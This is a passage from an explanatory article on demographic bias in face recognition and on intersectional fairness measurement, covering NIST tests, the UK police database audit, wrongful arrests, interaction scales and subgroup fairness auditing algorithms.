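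An early dispute was about the threshold for declaring a match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, reported that Amazon's software had falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, and that a disproportionate share of them were people of colour. The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80%. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Amazon responded that it recommended 99% for law enforcement and that the mix of people in the mugshot gallery could have skewed the result. The ACLU replied that a default that produces such errors is dangerous. Both sides seem to have a fair point, because error rates depend on the software's settings and customers often leave the defaults unchanged.

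### NIST's demographic tests

NIST tests face recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, using large collections of photographs that it does not release. Its 2019 study of demographic differences, still the usual starting point, found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

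NIST found that algorithms developed in the United States had high false positive rates in verification for Asians, African Americans and Native groups, with the highest rates for American Indians. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that training data matters, though NIST had not tested causes. NIST tested one-to-many search on 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. African American women had higher false positive rates in that test, but not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

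For its current verification results, last updated in March 2025, NIST divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares photographs of different people from the same group, who are harder to tell apart than two people picked at random. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

The software has become much more accurate since 2019, but the gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best-performing algorithm falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons and West African women over 65 about once in 50, a 358-fold difference before rounding. Across the ten best performers, the average false positive rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher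 for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

The last three ratios have the single-axis problem again. NIST's ratio for women against men averages over every region and age band, and its ratios between regions average over both sexes. Only the figures for the best and worst of the 50 groups describe combinations of these traits, but dividing one extreme of 50 noisy estimates by the other tends to exaggerate the difference. Cameras and lighting also vary between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. This is a vendor's estimate without published data, but it is a reason not to treat 358 as a typical multiplier.

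### The case that the gaps no longer matter

Defenders of face recognition argue that people should judge it by its best products and by absolute error rates. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) looked at the 17 most accurate verification algorithms in NIST's 2019 data, with thresholds set so that 0.01% of comparisons between white men gave a false match. More than half of the algorithms had false-match rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven of the top algorithms had no gap in false-match rates between these four groups.

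Neither comparison includes Black women. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, which makes much the same case, does include them in an example. One algorithm's false match rate was 0.025% for Black men, 2.5 times the rate for white men, and 0.1% for Black women, 10 times the rate for white men. The association stresses that even the highest rate is only one in a thousand.

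When unlocking a phone, it hardly matters if one group faces an error rate of one in a billion and another faces two in a billion. Such a gap matters more in police searches, which make millions of comparisons each. A department could set a stricter threshold, but applying the same threshold to everyone would still leave some groups with more false matches than others. NIST's photographs are also far better than a typical still from a security camera. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the best mugshot system's miss rate was about 18 times as high on visa pictures and kiosk images, and that some evidence suggests demographic gaps widen as the task gets harder. Nobody knows how much they would widen on poor surveillance images, because nobody has a large collection of them with known identities and demographic labels.

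The argument also assumes that buyers use the best software available. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, did not.

### The UK police database

British police search for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face recognition software they were using, a version released in 2020 by the German company Cognitec. Cognitec had already released several updates by then, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

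The laboratory published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies of 401 volunteers. Most of the volunteers came from acting and extras agencies, and the rest were teenage police cadets. The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (Asian, Black or white).

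The testers ran 3,513 searches in which the gallery included another picture of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. They ran another 3,914 searches in which the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any match above the threshold was false. The table gives the percentage of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one false match. Its last row instead gives the percentage of the first 3,513 searches that found the right person.

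| Group (volunteers) | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women (60) | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men (51) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women (53) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men (45) | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women (82) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men (86) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| *Right person found* | *97.4* | *99.0* | *99.5* | *99.8* |

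News reports highlighted the 9.9% figure for Black women. It means that when police search at a threshold of 0.8 for a Black woman who is not in the gallery, they have about a one in ten chance of getting back at least one wrong person. It is not the chance that a Black woman in the database becomes a suspect, or the share of reported matches that are wrong. The test included only 60 Black women, so the margin of error is wide, from roughly 5% to 15%, but the difference from Black men is far too large to be chance.

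At that threshold, nearly all of the excess false matches for Black people fell on women, while Black men and white women had almost no false matches. The separate results by race and by sex hid this, because false match rates of 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women suggest a moderate problem for both groups. Among Asian people, the rates for men and women did not differ significantly. At a lower threshold of 0.7, Black men had about three times the rate of white men, a gap that is nearly invisible at 0.8.

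A strict threshold creates another disparity. At 0.9 the software made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 83.0% of searches for Black men, compared with 90.5% for white men and 99.0% for Asian men. This makes the tool less useful for finding Black men, whether they are suspects or missing, while false matches at a looser threshold affect Black women more.

The Home Office conceded that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In its summary, it did not give the threshold the police used, but it said the software found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, so 9.9% may be nearer the bottom of the relevant range than the top.

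A lower similarity threshold gives police more potential suspects. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut false matches for Black women by almost nine-tenths, but would also have missed another 1.6% of true matches. The increase in missed matches would probably have been larger in police use, because blurred security footage gives lower similarity scores even for true matches.

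### Who ends up on the list

A false match harms the person in the database who is wrongly matched, not the unknown person in the probe photograph. Most false matches, but not all, are to someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore also calculated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. The table compares each group's share of these false candidates, at a threshold of 0.7, with its share of the arrests the laboratory used.

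| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded, correctly, that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm. When the probes were split equally between the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates, rather than 9%. But 9% is still about nine times their share of arrests, so the algorithm also has a large effect. Arrest figures are not a neutral baseline either, because they reflect decisions about whom to police.

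These shares would probably differ in the real database. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, while the real one is about a hundred times larger and, if it resembles the arrest figures, contains mostly white men. More faces from a group give the software more chances to find a lookalike in it. At the same threshold, false matches would therefore be more common for everyone than in the test, and the increase would be greatest for white men. That would narrow the relative gap between groups while making the search less reliable for everyone.

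The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. That standard is easy to meet if each group in the test has only a few dozen people. The old software met it for false matches at a setting of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) evaluates another algorithm, from the French company Idemia, for a new national matching service.

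### Human checks and wrongful arrests

The Home Office's main defence was that the software never makes decisions on its own. A trained operator looks at the possible matches, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test these checks, so its figures measure the algorithm's output, not how many innocent people police investigated.

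American cases show how such checks fail. Police in Missouri arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

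Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate for any group, and they include only the mistakes that came to light. The racial pattern fits the higher false positive rates, but it would also appear if police searched for Black suspects more often or kept more photographs of Black people. In each case described here, the arrest required both a bad match and police who treated it as stronger evidence than it was.

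Human review of the candidates is less of a safeguard than it seems. A search returns the most similar faces from a gallery of thousands or millions, so a wrong candidate will often look much like the suspect. An officer or witness who agrees that the faces match is partly repeating the software's comparison. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime, is a much better check.

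The Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use the database searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. They found that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without enough further checks, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

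Outside oversight had also been weak. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Essex Police, by contrast, identified possible accuracy and bias problems in its live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watch list, and paused deployments before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In November 2026 the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

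A watchdog will need better records than the police have kept. The inspectors found that forces did not always log the searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Without those logs, nobody can count how many false matches led to an investigation, or how many of those investigations were of Black women.

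## When a combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of its parts

In the British police test, at a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and zero for white men. Adding the effects of being Black and being a woman predicts a rate of 0.5% for Black women, but the actual rate was 9.9%. This looks like a numerical example of Crenshaw's "greater than the sum", though two effects can be combined in more than one way, and much of what people call intersectional involves no such excess.

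### Separate, additive and interactive disadvantage

A Black woman might lose one job because of her sex and later lose another because of her race. Kanubala and Valera call this sequential discrimination in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. Single-attribute tests can detect it if someone runs them on each occasion.

Two disadvantages can also affect the same decision and add up. If a lender takes 10 points off an applicant's score for being a woman and 10 for being Black, a Black woman loses 20. Kanubala and Valera call this multiple discrimination. They reserve "intersectional discrimination" for an effect that exists only for the combination, as when a lender treats white women and Black men the same as white men but rejects Black women. Statisticians call this an interaction. Many real cases probably involve both kinds of effect.

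To measure the interactive part, write r₀₀ for the rate of a bad outcome among people with neither disadvantaged attribute, r₁₀ and r₀₁ for the rates among people with only one of them, and r₁₁ for the rate among people with both. On the difference scale, the excess is

r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀.

It is zero if the effects simply add, so that r₁₁ = r₁₀ + r₀₁ − r₀₀. The background rate, r₀₀, is subtracted once because r₁₀ and r₀₁ both include it.

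The alternative is to multiply. Multiplying rates directly can predict a rate above 100%, so researchers usually multiply odds, where the odds o of an outcome with rate r are r / (1 − r). On this scale the interaction is

(o₁₁ × o₀₀) / (o₁₀ × o₀₁).

It equals 1 if the effects multiply and is above 1 if the combined group does worse than that.

### The Gender Shades figures on both scales

The choice between adding error rates and multiplying odds makes a large difference in Buolamwini and Gebru's results on parliamentary portraits. IBM's service misclassified 0.3% of lighter men, 7.1% of lighter women and 12.0% of darker men. If the error rates add, the expected rate for darker women is 12.0 + 7.1 − 0.3 = 18.8%. If the odds multiply, the expected odds are 0.136 × 0.0764 / 0.00301, or about 3.5, which is a rate of 78%. The actual rate was 34.7%, well above the additive prediction and well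 below the multiplicative one.

| Darker women's error rate (%) | IBM | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 34.7 | 34.5 | 20.8 |
| Predicted by adding | 18.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Excess over the sum, in points | 15.9 | 28.6 | 13.1 |
| Predicted by multiplying odds | 78 | 5.3 | undefined |

Face++'s error rate for darker women exceeds both the additive and multiplicative predictions. This holds even if its printed error rate for lighter women, 6.0%, should be about 9.8%, which would make the predictions 9.7% and 8.7% respectively. Microsoft's service made no errors on lighter men, so calculating its multiplicative prediction would require dividing by zero.

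IBM's 78% is hardly more reliable. The benchmark has about 385 lighter men, so an error rate of 0.3% means that the service misclassified one of them. Using the exact count instead of the rounded rate, multiplying predicts 80%. If the service had misclassified two lighter men, the prediction would have been about two-thirds, and if it had misclassified none, there would have been no prediction. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since the service would have had to misclassify at least eight lighter men for the prediction to fall below the observed rate. The additive prediction changes by only a quarter of a percentage point for each extra error.

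### Which scale to use

A difference in error rates can be converted into a number of people. Out of 1,000 darker women, IBM's service would misclassify 347, which is 159 more than predicted by adding the separate disadvantages for gender and skin type. Someone deciding where a repair would prevent the most errors needs that kind of number. In *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) consider the additive scale more relevant to both public health impact and causation.

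Researchers often report interactions on the multiplicative scale, largely because of their software. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds and expresses interactions as ratios by default. Bauer and colleagues reviewed 707 papers that applied intersectionality to quantitative research. Of the 123 that tested for interactions with logistic regression or similar models, only 9 took the extra steps to report them on the additive scale. Another 118 papers used regressions without any interaction term, which assumes that there is no interaction on the model's scale.

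Ratios do suit some questions, especially when disadvantages come one after another. Suppose an employer's first screening passes 80% of men and 40% of women, and its second passes 50% of the remaining white applicants and 25% of the remaining Black applicants. White men get offers 40% of the time, white women and Black men 20%, and Black women 10%. The first screening halves women's chances and the second halves Black applicants' chances, so Black women have a quarter of white men's chances. Adding the two 20-point losses would predict no offers for Black women, so their actual rate is 10 points higher than predicted on the difference scale. It would be absurd to conclude that the two screenings partly cancel out. A ratio describes this process better, and testing each stage separately would show where the problem is.

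A claim that a system has an "intersectional effect" is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure it. Giving all four rates is safer, because readers can then calculate the effect on either scale.

### What can cause an excess

Error rates can show an excess for dark-skinned women even if the system doesn't treat the combination of skin colour and gender specially. In the IBM team's portraits, 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that called a quarter of short-haired women men and made no other mistakes would have an error rate of 18% for dark-skinned women, 11.5% for light-skinned women and zero for all men. Adding the gender gap among light-skinned people (11.5 points) to the skin-colour gap among men (zero) gives an expected rate of 11.5% for dark-skinned women. Their rate would be 6.5 points higher than that, although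 the classifier ignores skin colour and treats short hair the same way on every woman.

The same structure complicates a philosophical dispute about Crenshaw's examples. She argued that Black women's circumstances had forced many more of them than white women to work outside the home, which kept them from meeting norms of femininity such as physical delicacy. Lawford-Smith and Phelan reply that this is exactly the sum of racism and sexism, because racism causes the poverty and sexism imposes the norm. But a table of rates would probably still show a disadvantage greater than the sum, because only women are penalized for being unfeminine and racism exposes more Black women to that penalty. Hair length played a similar role in the imaginary classifier.

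Lawford-Smith and Phelan's underlying question is whether the oppression is of a new kind. They accept that it sometimes is, and give the example of the myth of the Black "matriarch" who emasculates Black men, which would be hard to predict from general knowledge of racism and sexism. The question is reasonable, but four error rates can't answer it, because two familiar kinds of mistreatment can produce an excess and a new kind doesn't have to.

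Causal models try to represent the mechanism itself by specifying which variables affect which others, so they can distinguish a classifier that reacts to hair from one that reacts to the combination of skin and gender. Bauer and colleagues also mention "switch intersectionality", in which a causal pathway exists only for people at certain intersections. This is closer to what many people imagine when they hear that a disadvantage is more than the sum of its parts. The mechanism affects which repair would work, because better training pictures of short-haired women might fix the imaginary classifier but would not change a pathway unrelated to hair.

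### Trying to isolate the effect in algorithms

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use a causal model to look for individual cases of discrimination. When a bank refuses a woman a loan, they object to the ordinary comparison with men on the same salary, since her salary may itself be lower because she is a woman. In their example, the model estimates that a woman earning $35,000 would earn $50,796 as a man. Their method then compares how often the bank rejected k women similar to her and k men similar to that hypothetical man. If the bank rejected the women more often, the method flags a possible case of discrimination.

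They applied this to the records of 21,790 applicants to American law schools, using an admission rule that they wrote themselves, which combined grades with test scores and admitted 2.3% of applicants. They counted cases among the roughly 1,830 non-white women in two ways:

- Multiple discrimination: the method has to flag the applicant when it tests for race and again when it tests for sex.
- Intersectional discrimination: the method tests once, treating "non-white woman" as a single attribute and everyone else as the comparison.

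With k = 15, the first count was 8 cases and the second was 130, including those 8. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a law recognising only multiple discrimination would miss most intersectional cases.

The 122 extra cases are less intersectional than they seem. In the separate test for race, the admission rule rejected on average 93% of the applicants similar to these women and 23% of those in the comparison group. In the test for sex, the figures were 96% and 94%. On average, these women had a strong race claim and almost no sex claim, which is why they failed a test that required both. Race also dominates the single test, because about 92% of the applicants outside the group of non-white women are white. Alvarez and Ruggieri say the counts differ mainly because one attribute has a stronger influence than the other.

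Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiment is good evidence that requiring proof on each attribute separately misses valid complaints. It isn't evidence of an effect that exists only for the combination, and Kanubala and Valera make a similar criticism. The counts also depend on the causal model, which assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of its variables. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the model as something the parties to a dispute should agree on, since no one can check it against a known truth.

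Kanubala and Valera generated five synthetic sets of 10,000 loan decisions, so they knew what bias each set contained: none, bias on one attribute, additive bias, bias only against the combination of attributes, or a mixture of the last two. They then ran several published measures of intersectional fairness on each set. Scores were higher for additive bias than for bias against the combination alone, and rose as either kind grew stronger.

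Several fairness measures compare the best-treated group with the worst-treated, so they can give the same score to additive and interactive bias. Suppose one lender approves 80% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, while another approves 40% of Black women and 80% of every other group. The first lender's bias is purely additive and the second's is purely interactive, but in both cases the lowest approval rate is half the highest.

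The finding that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias is weaker, because it depends on how much of each bias the researchers put into the data. They also rescaled every measure so that its lowest score across the five sets became 0 and its highest became 1, which hides how large the gaps were.

Their formal definition has a problem too, because it counts discrimination as purely intersectional only if the average effects of race and sex are both zero. With four groups of equal size, that means r₁₁ + r₁₀ = r₀₁ + r₀₀ and r₁₁ + r₀₁ = r₁₀ + r₀₀. Adding the two equations gives r₁₁ = r₀₀, so Black women would have to fare exactly as well as white men. The lender that turns away only Black women doesn't meet the definition, because its rejections lower the averages for women and for Black people. The excess formula avoids this by measuring each separate effect against people with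 neither attribute.

### Whether a complaint requires an excess

Some researchers treat intersectionality as being only about this excess. *Incorporating intersectionality theory into population health research methodology* (2014) describes intersectionality theory as developed to address effects of sex and race that are not additive. A reader could easily conclude from this that a group without an excess faces no intersectional disadvantage.

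A person who suffers from both racism and sexism is no less wronged when the two effects simply add up. If IBM's service had misclassified exactly 18.8% of darker women, the excess would have been zero, but their error rate would still have been about 60 times that of lighter men and the highest of the four groups. *Understanding unequal ageing* notes that large health differences between intersectional groups are mostly additive, and rejects the idea that a missing interaction refutes intersectionality. Bauer and colleagues similarly regard intersectionality as a framework for asking questions about groups and power, not as a prediction that the most marginalised group will always do worst.

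A group can be seriously disadvantaged even when the excess is negative, meaning that its combined disadvantage is less than the sum of its parts. *When social identities intersect* compared stunted growth in groups of children in India with that in Hindu children from the more privileged castes. On a relative scale where zero means no difference, the disparity was 0.16 for being Muslim and 0.11 for belonging to the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes. For children with both disadvantages it was 0.17, which is 0.10 less than the sum. These children were still worse off than the privileged group, and no better off than children with only one of the disadvantages.

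Ranking groups by their excess can also mislead a government that wants to find the people most often left out. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used census records of 10.7 million people to examine who lacked social security. Indigenous women with disabilities had the largest excess, at 1.6 percentage points, and 19.8% of them lacked coverage. Indigenous men with disabilities had an excess of only 0.6 points, but 22.1% of them lacked coverage.

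The amount by which a combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of its parts can help engineers work out what to repair. IBM's error rate was 34.4 points higher for darker women than for lighter men. Of that gap, 11.7 points match the effect of darker skin among men, and 6.8 match the effect of being a woman among people with lighter skin. If IBM had removed only those two effects, its service would still have misclassified about 16% of darker women. Engineers who test only on darker men and lighter women would not see those remaining errors.

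## Fairness metrics for combinations of attributes

A system can look fair on each attribute separately because its makers trained it to. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population divided evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it has perfect statistical parity on both attributes, but it rejects every Black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and found that standard training methods can produce similar violations on real data even when no one intends it.

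Most real cases are probably milder. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white men, white women and Black men but 30% of Black women, and the four groups of applicants are equally large. The selection rate is then 40% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.80. The ratio of Black to white applicants' selection rates is also 0.80. Both ratios just meet the four-fifths rule, an American regulatory guideline under which a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. But the selection rate for Black women is 0.60 times that of each other group, well below the threshold.

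### Weighted gaps, ratios and calibration

Subgroup fairness requires a fairness metric to hold across a large, specified family of groups, including combinations of attributes. In Kearns and colleagues' version for statistical parity, every group g in the family must satisfy

P(g) × |P(accept) − P(accept | g)| ≤ γ.

P(g) is the group's share of the population, and γ is the largest weighted gap the user will tolerate. The gap is weighted because a small group's rate is hard to estimate from limited data. A parallel definition for false positive rates counts only people whose true outcome is negative.

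The employer selects 45% of all applicants. Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 15 points lower, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The weighted gap for women as a whole is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An auditor who set γ at 0.03 would pass the employer on sex and race separately, but fail it for its selection rate for Black women.

A limit of γ on each of the four combinations guarantees a limit of only 2γ for women or for Black people. If the gaps keep their signs, the figure for women is the sum of the figures for white women (+0.0125) and Black women (−0.0375). These partly cancel, but two gaps in the same direction would add up. Including the broad groups in the family as well holds them to the same limit as the combinations.

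Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, observed the problem in the COMPAS data, where the largest weighted gap was 0.0604 across combinations of race and gender but 0.0656 for gender alone. Their own definition, differential fairness, compares groups with one another instead of with the average. It also drops the size weight, which they think discounts minorities. For every outcome y and every pair of groups a and b,

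e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | a) / P(y | b) ≤ e^ε.

If all groups have the same rates, ε is 0. A ratio of 0.80 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The employer's largest ratio is 50% to 30%, so ε is ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51.

| | Selection rates | Largest weighted gap | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme classifier, by sex or race alone | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme classifier, by combination | 0% or 100% | 0.125 | infinite |
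| Employer, by sex or race alone | 40% and 50% | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| Employer, by combination | 30% or 50% | 0.0375 | 0.51 |

Differential fairness across combinations of attributes does carry over to single attributes. Women's selection rate is an average of the rates for Black and white women, so it lies between them. Merging groups therefore cannot widen the range between the highest and lowest rates, so the ε for all combinations is an upper limit on the ε for any attribute alone.

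Because ε takes every outcome into account, rejection rates count as well as acceptance rates. In a made-up example of university admissions, Foulds and colleagues give four groups acceptance rates of 93%, 87%, 73% and 69%. The highest acceptance rate is only 1.35 times the lowest, but the least successful group's rejection rate is 4.5 times that of the most successful, which sets ε at 1.51. Ratios can also exaggerate small differences in rare outcomes. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, ε is 0.69, higher than for the employer who selects 50% and 30%.

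A small group may have no accepted members by chance, which makes ε infinite. To avoid this, Foulds and colleagues offer a version that adds a small constant to each count. But with many attributes, most groups are nearly empty, and Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) note in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that the constant then determines the result.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended calibration in a similar way and called the result multicalibration. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, the share of people with a score of v who turn out positive must be approximately v in every group in the family. Suppose 60% of Black defendants with a score of 0.6 reoffend, so the score is calibrated for them. If three-quarters of these defendants are men, and 65% of the men reoffend, then only 45% of the women do. The score overstates the women's risk by a third,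 so multicalibration requires a correction.

Exact calibration for every combination of attributes also guarantees calibration for each single attribute. If people with score v reoffend at rate v in every subgroup, they still do so when the subgroups are merged. But calibration does not equalise selection rates or error rates where base rates differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues explained. Foulds and colleagues therefore consider it weaker from a civil rights perspective, though they accept such definitions where the harm comes from wrong predictions. Checking whether the employer meets this standard requires scores and later outcomes as well as selection rates.

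### Checking very many groups

In the General Motors case, Judge Wangelin worried that combined claims would let protected classes multiply without limit. The number of possible groups is finite but grows fast as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups if every attribute is specified, and 59,048 if a definition may leave some attributes open, as "women over 60" leaves race open.

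An imperfect classifier cannot be fair to every conceivable group, because it is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that can be described simply in terms of protected attributes. These could be conjunctions, such as "Black and female and over 60", or linear groups, which contain everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off. For simple families like these, a reasonably large sample is enough to estimate all the weighted gaps at once, which leaves computing time as the remaining problem.

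"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which a program has to find a simple rule that predicts a yes-or-no label better than a coin toss, even if no simple rule fits the data perfectly. The two problems are linked because unequal treatment makes decisions predictable from protected attributes. Suppose a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, in a population divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Blind guesses about its decisions are right half the time, but guessing "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, a rule that uses only protected attributes and beats blind guessing must pick out people whom the system treats differently.

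Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve weak agnostic learning quickly on all data, even for conjunctions or linear groups, and the same is therefore true of auditing. This hardly matters with two or three attributes, because a computer can check every group. Auditors working with a dozen or more may need search methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. If such a method finds a badly treated group, anyone can confirm it by calculating that group's rate, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

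The proof concerns the worst possible data, and real data might be easier. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, studied attributes that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. They found an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the most unfair linear group. Its running time grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of attributes, but rises steeply with the desired precision. The algorithm works only for linear groups that contain exactly half of the population. For linear groups of any size, they showed that even deciding whether an unfair one exists is intractable, assuming that a problem cryptographers rely on is as hard as they believe.

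This is a small advance for intersectional audits because groups such as Black women over 60 make up less than half of ordinary populations, and race and sex do not follow a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues consider conjunctions more natural for auditing but leave open whether using them allows a better guarantee.

### Training as a game

An auditing method can also help to train a fairer system. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a Learner that builds classifiers and an Auditor that looks for groups they treat unfairly. Their practical version aims for similar false positive rates and works as follows:

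1. The Learner starts with any classifier.
2. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, it imposes a penalty for that group.
3. The Learner builds a new classifier that minimises its errors plus the average of all penalties so far. If a group has had too many false positives, each further one costs more. If it has had too few, each one costs less.
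4. The two programs repeat these steps thousands of times. The final system keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

Because the choice is random, two identical applicants can receive different decisions, which may be hard to justify to the one who gets the worse one. This version is guaranteed to reach the best solution only as the number of steps goes to infinity, and only if both programs solve their own search problems perfectly. A more complicated version gets close in a polynomial number of steps but needs the same perfect searches.

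Kearns and colleagues tried the game on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities by 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor could form linear groups from 18 features related to race, such as each racial group's share of residents and average income. Both programs used ordinary linear regression in place of a perfect search. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

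A program that called every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The game produced programs ranging from one with a 12% error rate and a largest weighted gap of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no gap that the Auditor could find. Eliminating the measured unfairness lost half of the improvement over the trivial program. Even a weighted gap of 0.025 would allow a false positive rate 25 points from the average for a group of low-crime communities making up a tenth of the data.

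The experiment showed that the method can work in practice, but it was an easy test. The records describe communities instead of people, and Kearns and colleagues measured the results on the same data they used for training. The Auditor's regression could also have missed groups with larger disparities.

Němeček and colleagues found that it does miss them. They searched for unfair groups with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable can be 1 or 0 to show whether an attribute is part of the group's definition. The solver can rule out many groups at once, so it can sometimes prove that no worse group exists, although the search may take exponentially long.

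They used five datasets from the 2018 US Census survey of California, with up to 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible conjunctions. In samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the most unfair conjunctions and proved that none were worse. For linear groups, it ran out of time before it could prove this, but it consistently found notably worse groups than Kearns and colleagues' software did. An audit using that software could therefore pass a system that a better search would fail. Hsu and colleagues warn that the rounding and shortcuts that help make commercial solvers fast can also make them wrongly report that no solution exists, so the proofs call for some caution.

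Němeček and colleagues added constraints during training only as needed, rather than imposing all 56 million. Their solver proposed a classifier, searched for a group for which it exceeded the limit, added a constraint for that group and tried again. It never needed more than 47 constraints. Accuracy was modestly lower than that of a classifier trained without fairness constraints. On new data, violations for conjunctions were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

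So few constraints were enough partly because each group's gap is weighted by its size. The usual limit was γ = 0.01, and no group with less than 1% of the people can have a weighted gap above that. The training samples had 10,000 people. In the largest dataset, each person belonged to 4,095 of the 56 million conjunctions, so at most about 410,000 conjunctions could have 100 or more members. The other 99% were too small to break the limit, however badly the classifier treated them.

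### Training with a penalty

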